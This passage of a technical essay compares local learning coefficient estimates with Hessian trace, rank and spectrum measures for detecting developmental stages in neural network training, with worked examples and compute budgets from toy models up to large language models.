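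Some of the early estimates of the local learning coefficient were negative because the sampler, with fixed settings, sometimes left a poor arrangement for one with a lower loss. Chen and colleagues corrected this at known arrangements by choosing a step size for each group. That correction is not possible in a training run whose path is unknown.

Bayesian learning and gradient descent also behave differently in this model. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the Bayesian posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. When they sampled the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700. But in their gradient descent runs, they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon.

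### A control without a transition

If the LLC marks transitions, it should change less when no transition occurs. An informal 2026 experiment tested this on the toy model of superposition. The transition was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00. At the main setting, where each feature was absent from 70 percent of inputs, only about a quarter of 20 training runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen steps.

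In the control, each feature was absent from only 30 percent of inputs. At this sparsity, the network stores just two features, one per dimension, and has no such transition. But the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much as in the main setting.

Features emerged at around step 700, long before the jump in effective rank, but the LLC estimate changed at the jump and not when the features emerged. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a large change in the estimate as a sign that a circuit is forming, and it also shows the danger of relying on a single training run.

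The threefold difference is harder to interpret. Features were active in 70 percent of the control inputs, compared with 30 percent at the main setting, which would make the curvature of the loss along a feature's weights about 2.3 times as large. Under strong localization, the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to curvature, so this alone could explain much of the difference. The write-up does not define drift precisely, and it gives no sampler settings or error bars. The control network also learned two features, so some change in its LLC would be expected.

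The result in the LLC's favour also has a weakness, because the jump came late in training. If the estimate was rising throughout, it would be higher at the jump than at a random step even if it were unrelated to the transition. A better test would apply the plateau rule to both settings and compare the number and timing of the boundaries.

How transitions are dated also matters. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 superposition models to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The trend was upward when transitions were identified from a smoothed loss curve, but downward with a cruder method that used no smoothing. Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. The same test gave the expected trend, but with a poor fit, in the 168 of 500 modular addition networks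 that grokked.

### Sorting lists

In both tasks so far, something simpler than the LLC also shows the transition. By contrast, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small transformer whose LLC estimate reflects a reorganization that accuracy does not show. The model has two attention heads and learns to sort numbers within about a hundred steps. The loss and the LLC estimate then level off while both heads copy the same range of numbers. Around step 1,000, the heads begin to divide the range between them and the LLC estimate falls, although accuracy is already 100 percent.

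The fall in the LLC estimate is not specific to this reorganization, because it also occurs, more weakly, in a model with one head, which cannot divide the computation between heads. When the training data contain noise, the two heads settle into opposite roles, but the LLC estimate does not fall.

The experiments also tracked the combined rank of the matrices that describe what each head attends to and copies. Without weight decay, this rank stayed constant while the heads specialized and the LLC estimate fell. Like the effective rank in modular addition, it is a rank of weights and provides only weak evidence about the Hessian rank.

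### Networks that compute zero

Muta and Imaizumi compared LLC estimates with complete Hessian spectra at constructed solutions, not during training. Their networks have three inputs and one output, and they output zero at every solution. In the last hidden layer, some units have zero incoming weights and the others have zero outgoing weights. The remaining weights are random.

For GELU networks with one hidden layer of five units, one can work out the first few cases by hand:

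| Units with zero incoming weights | Units with zero outgoing weights | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |

A unit with zero outgoing weight adds one quadratic direction, the outgoing weight itself. A unit with zero incoming weights adds three, one for each input. A second unit of this kind adds none, because GELU is nearly linear close to zero, so both units can produce only the same three linear functions. In the three directions where their linear effects cancel, a weaker, curved effect remains and the loss is quartic. Together, these directions add 3/4 to λ but nothing to the rank.

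Muta and Imaizumi estimated λ with a sampler and plotted 2λ̂ against the eigenvalues in descending order. In the GELU networks, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. The eigenvalues decayed gradually, so no clear cutoff separated the large ones from the small ones.

In the ReLU networks, the pattern was unclear. Muta and Imaizumi's theorem does not cover ReLU, and units with zero incoming weights have inputs exactly at its kink. If such a unit has outgoing weight a, giving it small incoming weights u raises the average loss quadratically, by about ½a²|u|². But most software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so the computed Hessian has zero eigenvalues in these directions. The computed rank would then be too low, while the rise in loss would still affect the sampler.

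### Using 2λ̂ as a cut-off

Muta and Imaizumi propose using this comparison to decide which eigenvalues count as zero. The rank is at most 2λ, so if 2λ is 7, at most seven eigenvalues can be truly nonzero. One would keep the seven largest and treat the rest as zero, which would replace an arbitrary curvature threshold with one based on theory.

However, the guarantee applies to the true λ, and a sampler returns only an estimate, λ̂. If localization makes the estimate too low, the rule discards nonzero eigenvalues. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, the true 2λ is 3, but the sampler would give a 2λ̂ of about 1.1, so the rule would keep one eigenvalue and treat the other two as zero. The result then depends on an arbitrary choice of sampler settings instead of an arbitrary eigenvalue threshold.

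Lakkapragada found underestimates of this kind when fitting polynomials. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model, so λ should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes different coefficients give the same function. This cannot be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. (With only 500 samples, it could be part of the reason at degrees of 500 or more.)

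Very small curvature is a more likely cause. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the curvature of the squared loss along the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 10⁻⁷, far too small for a typical sampler to detect. In linear networks, where the curvature is less uneven, Lakkapragada's estimates were only about 10 to 15 percent below the theoretical values.

The cut-off has another drawback for comparing the two measures. If 2λ̂ determines how many eigenvalues to count, the rank curve is largely a copy of the LLC curve, so it could no longer serve as independent evidence for a stage boundary.

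### Hessian spectra during training

The experiments closest to the full-spectrum test that Wang and colleagues proposed each cover only part of it.

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) tracks the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues of a model whose training stalls on a plateau before a sudden transition. In a typical case, they are about 2.8 and −0.005 on the plateau, so the network is near a saddle and λ is not defined there. At the transition, the largest eigenvalue jumps to between 30 and 80. After training converges, the smallest is about +0.0001, which the paper interprets as the first true local minimum of the run. That conclusion is too strong, because power iteration can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue but never underestimate it, so some slightly negative eigenvalues may remain.

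The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues may also be informative. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which, given enough data, gradient descent reaches a point where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues whose eigenvectors align with hard-to-learn features. The paper offers this as an explanation of grokking, in which the network first overfits and then follows the negative curvature towards those features. Counting negative eigenvalues could detect this curvature, which a count that ignores signs might miss.

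Other papers have studied the many Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) uses the Lanczos algorithm to track the share of zero eigenvalues throughout the training of an image classifier, but the classifier has no known stages to compare that share with. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), which also studies grokking, finds a large share of the eigenvalues near zero with three optimizers.

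The toy model of superposition would be a good place to run the full test. Its Hessian is only 18 by 18, so one can compute every eigenvalue at every checkpoint. The expected ranks are known at the pentagons and the hexagon, and the weights show when the network reaches each one. Checkpoints near squares would need extra care because of the kinks.

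## What each costs and which to run

Both measures take almost no compute on the toy model of superposition, which has 18 parameters. On a language model, the compute budget limits how well one can estimate either of them.

### Cost per checkpoint

A convenient unit of compute is one gradient evaluation on one context, meaning a forward and backward pass over one training sequence. A Hessian-vector product on one context counts as two units. Granziol and Juarev found that the rest of a Lanczos step added less than 2 percent to this in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

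In these units, Wang and colleagues spent the following at each checkpoint of the two-layer language model:

| Measure | Settings | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 50 probes, 100 samples | 50 × 100 × 2 = 10,000 |
| Approximate rank | Degree 100, 1 probe, 3 samples | 100 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 600 |
| LLC estimate | 4 chains, 200 steps, batches of 100 | 4 × 200 × 100 = 80,000 |

The LLC figure is based on the batch size that Hoogland and colleagues used, since Wang and colleagues do not state theirs. Even with one context per batch, estimating the LLC would have taken 800 evaluations, more than the rank took.

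Wang and colleagues call the rank more computationally intensive than the trace, which is true when both use the same number of probes and samples. With the trace's 50 probes and 100 samples, the rank would have needed a million evaluations per checkpoint, 12.5 times as many as the LLC. They used fewer of both, so the rank needed the fewest evaluations of the three. With as many evaluations as the LLC estimate took, they could have estimated the rank using 100 samples, one probe and a degree of 400.

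Training this model took 50,000 steps with batches of 100, or 5 million evaluations. One LLC estimate therefore needs 1.6 percent as many evaluations as training, and a curve with 100 checkpoints needs 1.6 times as many. With the 20 chains that Hoogland and colleagues used, the curve would need 8 times as many evaluations as training.

Hoogland and colleagues report that computing the LLC curve took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU for their first two-layer run and about 125 hours for the one-layer model. The curves for later two-layer runs used fewer chains and took only about 2 TPU hours each. Going from 20 chains to one would cut the time by at most a factor of 20, so the hardware, the number of checkpoints or the code must explain the rest of the hundredfold reduction. If the 200 hours covered one checkpoint every 100 training steps, the GPU did about a million evaluations per hour.

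The regression transformer took up to 72 CPU hours per training run. It used much longer chains, with 51 million evaluations per checkpoint, but it has very short contexts and about 65 times fewer parameters.

### How the cost grows with model size

The Hessian's trace, largest eigenvalues and approximate rank need only Hessian-vector products, and the compute for each product grows linearly with the number of parameters, as it does for a gradient. Hoogland and colleagues describe LLC estimation as more scalable than the Hessian because its compute seems to grow roughly linearly, while that of the full Hessian grows quadratically. The quadratic growth applies only to the explicit matrix, which isn't needed for the trace and largest eigenvalues they computed.

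For the explicit matrix, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* gives memory that grows with the square of the parameter count and a decomposition time that grows with its cube:

| Parameters | Memory, 32-bit | Memory, 64-bit | Time to find all eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 GB | 20 GB | About 3 minutes |
| 3 million | 36 TB | 72 TB | Over a year |

The times assume a standard algorithm, which takes about (4/3)d³ operations for d parameters, and a computer that sustains a trillion operations per second. Real programs are often slower, but the 50,000-parameter case is clearly feasible and the other is not.

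64-bit arithmetic is worth the extra compute. For 50,000 parameters, the usual cut-off below which an eigenvalue counts as zero is about 0.6 percent of the largest eigenvalue in 32-bit arithmetic, which would hide many shallow directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, the cut-off is about 10⁻¹¹ of the largest.

Linear growth also requires the number of products or sampling steps to stay the same. Hoogland and colleagues expect between 100 and 10,000 sampling steps to be enough at any model size. But both the sampler and the polynomial count need more steps as the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the threshold, so a larger model with a wider spectrum would take more compute than linear growth predicts.

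### The cost of tuning

Estimating the LLC takes 80,000 evaluations per checkpoint, not counting the search for sampler settings that work. Hoogland and colleagues tried 144 combinations of settings for the regression transformer. On the language model, a search of that size with one chain per combination would take 2.9 million evaluations, as many as 36 finished estimates.

Settings from one experiment may not suit the next. Across five experiments, Lakkapragada used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, a 300-fold range. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) looked for settings that were stable at every checkpoint, then ran the sampler at each one and inspected the loss traces. It tuned two kinds of model separately and calls the best way to tune an open question. If the settings fail at one checkpoint, the whole curve has to be recomputed, so testing the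 early checkpoints first saves time.

One shortcut is to narrow the search on a deep linear network, where the true λ is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* did this for RMSProp-SGLD and found that two of its extra settings, the decay rate and the stability constant, mattered little within a certain range. One can therefore fix those two and search only over the step size, γ and nβ.

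The Hessian measures need much less tuning. The trace has no sensitive settings, and a single Lanczos run gives the rank at every threshold.

### Reliability

**Sensitivity to settings.** The LLC estimate and the approximate rank both depend on arbitrary choices. The rank's dependence is easier to see because a single spectrum shows all of it, while estimating the LLC at each new value of γ requires new chains. Sampling can also fail unnoticed, as plain SGLD sometimes did in *From Global to Local*. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their LLC estimates more than the values, and the order is enough to show whether the LLC rose or fell.

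**Noise between seeds.** At the published settings, the random errors of the LLC estimate and the trace are both a few percent. The LLC estimate of the regression transformer varied by 4.2 between seeds, or about 2.5 percent of its total rise of 170. For a trace from 50 probes, the standard error is at most 0.2 × √(largest eigenvalue × trace) if no eigenvalue is negative. For the language model, with a largest eigenvalue of about 5,000 and a trace of about 100,000, that is 4.5 percent. But the trace changes a hundredfold during training, while some LLC stages involve changes of only 1 or 2 percent. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for the LLC, even though its relative error is no larger. (The trace also has an error from using only 100 samples, which this formula leaves out.)

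At a checkpoint away from a minimum, the loss has a nonzero gradient g, which lowers the LLC estimate. By Cai's formula for a loss with no curvature, the reduction is 4.5|g|² at Wang and colleagues' settings, and positive curvature makes it smaller. To estimate |g|² without sampling noise inflating the result, one can average the gradient over two separate sets of 500 contexts and take the inner product of the two averages. This takes 1,000 evaluations, few enough to run at every checkpoint.

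Negative eigenvalues, which even a finished model may have, can cancel positive ones in the Hessian trace. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, although they measured them on Wikipedia text rather than the model's training data.

**Dependence on parametrization.** The true λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, which Cullen and colleagues count as an advantage of the LLC, but the estimate does, because the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint depends on distances between parameters. Suppose rescaling a parameter by a factor of ten raises the eigenvalue in its direction from 1 to 100. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, that direction's contribution to the estimate rises from 0.065 to 0.47, while its contribution to the trace rises from 1 to 100 and its contribution to a count of eigenvalues above 6.7 rises from 0 to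 1. The estimate is less sensitive to the rescaling than the trace is.

**False alarms.** Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for any of these measures on transformers. Running more of them makes a false alarm more likely. If five independent curves each had a 10 percent chance of turning near a given step by accident, the chance that at least one would is 41 percent. One should therefore choose which curve defines the stage boundaries before computing any of them.

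### When the measures disagree

The measures are comparable only if they use the same loss, the same data and the same threshold, which for the LLC estimate is γ/(nβ). With a resolved spectrum, one can then compute half of MacKay's effective dimension at that threshold. This quadratic prediction is the value a perfect sampler would return in a quadratic basin. Comparing the LLC estimate with it is more informative than comparing the estimate with the rank, provided any negative eigenvalues are much smaller in magnitude than the threshold.

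**If the LLC estimate moves and the rank does not**, the cause may be the rank's hard threshold rather than higher-order degeneracy. For example, if 100 eigenvalues grow from 1 to 5, the number above 6.7 stays the same, but the LLC estimate predicted from them rises from 6.5 to 21.4. If the prediction moves with the estimate, the ordinary curvature has changed and the rank stayed the same because of its threshold. If the prediction stays still, the next step is to check the slope and look for escaped chains. Higher-order degeneracy becomes a reasonable explanation only if the change remains after these checks and after repeated sampling with smaller step sizes. Shirodkar's scan can then test individual flat directions, if one of its detectors can find them.

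**The rank changes and the LLC estimate does not.** If the change in rank appears at only one threshold, a few eigenvalues have probably drifted across it. If it appears at several, the LLC sampler may be too noisy to detect the corresponding change in λ. Each constant direction that becomes quadratic adds only 1/2 to λ, so a change in rank of less than about 24 could easily go unnoticed in the regression transformer, where the difference between two independent LLC estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.9. A large, repeatable change in rank with a steady LLC may be an early sign of new structure, as when the spare unit of the 3-2-10 linear network gained outgoing weights. The network's weights and behaviour near that step are then worth examining.

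If only the Hessian trace changes, directions already far above the threshold have probably become steeper or shallower, perhaps only because the scale of the weights changed. A change in the trace alone is therefore weak evidence for a stage boundary, and isn't enough to accept one unless an independent measure of behaviour changes at the same time.

### A network small enough for its exact spectrum

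For models with up to about 50,000 parameters, the Hessian spectrum should come first. Its main practical limit is the amount of data. The regression transformer makes eight predictions per context, so with 1,024 contexts the output-response part of its Hessian has a rank of at most 8,192, far below its 51,717 parameters. Raising this cap to the parameter count takes about 6,500 contexts. The full Hessian would then take about 670 million evaluations per checkpoint, as many as 13 LLC estimates with the published settings.

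The output-response part of the Hessian takes far less compute on its own. For squared error, it is the average over all predictions of each prediction's gradient times its own transpose. With 52,000 predictions, that takes 52,000 gradient evaluations and a large matrix multiplication, about a thousandth of the compute for one LLC estimate. One can compute this part at every checkpoint and the full Hessian only at checkpoints near possible stage boundaries.

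If the network fits its data perfectly and has smooth activations, a quick test can show that the sampler is unnecessary. The test is to move all the parameters a tiny distance in a random direction and recompute the output-response rank. If the rank has not risen, λ is exactly half of it. The reason, which comes from Graziani's proof for polynomial networks, is that a small enough change cannot lower the rank. If the change does not raise it either, the rank is constant nearby, and suitable coordinates make the loss purely quadratic. In the 3-2-10 linear network with an unused second unit, the rank rises from 12 to 22, so the test does not rule out a higher λ, and λ is in fact 7 instead of 6. However, a rise does not prove that λ is higher, and tiny new eigenvalues can be hard to tell from rounding error.

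If the rank rises, or if the LLC might change while the rank stays the same, the sampler should be run next, with weak localization and long chains. Disagreements between the rank and the LLC estimate can be interpreted most confidently in these networks because the spectrum is exact. An estimate clearly below half the exact rank must be wrong, since the true λ can't be lower than that. An estimate that stays above the quadratic prediction as γ and the step size shrink is good evidence of higher-order degeneracy.

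### A model of a few million parameters

The Hessian trace is the best choice for a pilot run here. It takes an eighth as much compute as the LLC, needs almost no tuning, and shows roughly where to place the checkpoints. A few steps of power iteration also give the largest eigenvalue, which helps in choosing the sampler's step size. The main curve should then be the LLC, because it has the best record on transformers. A Lanczos run of 400 steps on 100 contexts with one probe takes as much compute as an LLC estimate and can separate eigenvalues that differ by about half a percent of the largest one. Storing all the Lanczos vectors for the language model takes about 5.4 GB.

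A budget for 100 checkpoints of that model might be:

| Step | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| Hessian trace at every checkpoint | 1.0 million |
| Search over 144 sampler settings, one chain each | 2.9 million |
| Three best settings at five other checkpoints | 1.2 million |
| LLC curve | 8.0 million |
| LLC curve at a second value of γ | 8.0 million |
| Four more sampler seeds at ten checkpoints | 3.2 million |
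| Lanczos spectrum at every checkpoint | 8.0 million |
| Total | 32.3 million |

This is about 6.5 times the compute needed to train the model, or 32 A100 hours at a million evaluations per hour. The first LLC curve uses only about a third of the LLC compute. A smaller version leaves out the second curve and the extra seeds and computes the spectrum at only 20 checkpoints, on both sides of each LLC boundary. It takes 14.7 million evaluations, about as much compute as three training runs, but gives no estimate of the sampling error. If there is enough compute for only one addition, the second value of γ is the best choice because it shows whether the boundaries depend on the sampler.

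When the whole-model curves disagree, one can look at single attention heads. Each head in this model has 32,768 weights (four 256 × 32 matrices), so its exact Hessian fits in 8.6 GB. With 100 contexts, computing it takes about 6.6 million evaluations, the same number as 82 LLC estimates, so it is practical only at a few checkpoints. It would still be a much better test of the rank than the published one.

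For a model of this size, a boundary in the LLC curve is credible if it appears at both values of γ and coincides with a change in behaviour, even if the rank does not change. A boundary that appears only in the rank needs to hold at several thresholds and with a second probe. If the LLC estimate differs from the quadratic prediction, the cause could be higher-order degeneracy or the shape of the loss farther from the checkpoint, and at this scale it may be impossible to tell which.

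### A large language model

Granziol and Juarev timed a Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter model at 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, using 64 contexts. If a gradient takes half as long, the costs are:

| Measure | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace, 50 probes | 8 minutes | 13 hours |
| Approximate rank, degree 100, one probe | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| LLC estimate, 4 chains of 200 steps | 62 minutes | 104 hours |

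Another timing in the same paper is about half as fast per context, so these figures could double.

The approximate rank is feasible to compute but not very useful at this degree, because it cannot separate shallow directions from flat ones. Lanczos is limited by memory, since storing 100 vectors for this model would take 6.4 TB even in 16-bit numbers. Researchers have therefore used very few steps. *HessFormer* (2025) describes a run on a 70-billion-parameter model that was stopped at ten steps because repeated copies of eigenvalues began to appear. Granziol and Juarev also took ten steps for the 120-billion-parameter model. Ten steps show the extremes of the spectrum but give little information about how many directions are flat. The polynomial method scales better because it keeps only a few vectors in memory, but a low threshold would require thousands of products.

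Data may be less of a constraint. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as many examples barely changed the spectrum of a 160-million-parameter model. Their smaller set already had about 1,000 examples, so this does not show that three would be enough.

The trace should again come first, at perhaps 20 or 30 checkpoints. The LLC should come next, near the steps where the trace or the model's behaviour changes, using RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easier to see. Restricting the LLC to a few attention heads or layers makes the result easier to interpret, but saves less compute than expected because each step still runs the whole model. A rank for the whole model isn't worth computing with current methods.

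Compressibility is a better second measure at this scale, since it tracked the LLC estimates in the models that Urdshals and colleagues tested. Measuring it needs no gradients. Testing six levels of weight precision on 1,000 contexts takes 6,000 forward passes, which use about as much compute as 2,000 gradient evaluations.

If the LLC estimate changes but the trace does not, a matching change in compressibility makes a sampling error less likely, but it does not show whether the cause is higher-order degeneracy or many shallow directions. If only the trace changes, the steepest directions have probably changed, and there is little reason to declare a new stage. If only a coarse rank estimate changes, the most likely causes are its threshold and the error in its polynomial approximation. In all three cases, the step is only a candidate boundary until a separate test of the model's behaviour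 or internal structure shows a change there.
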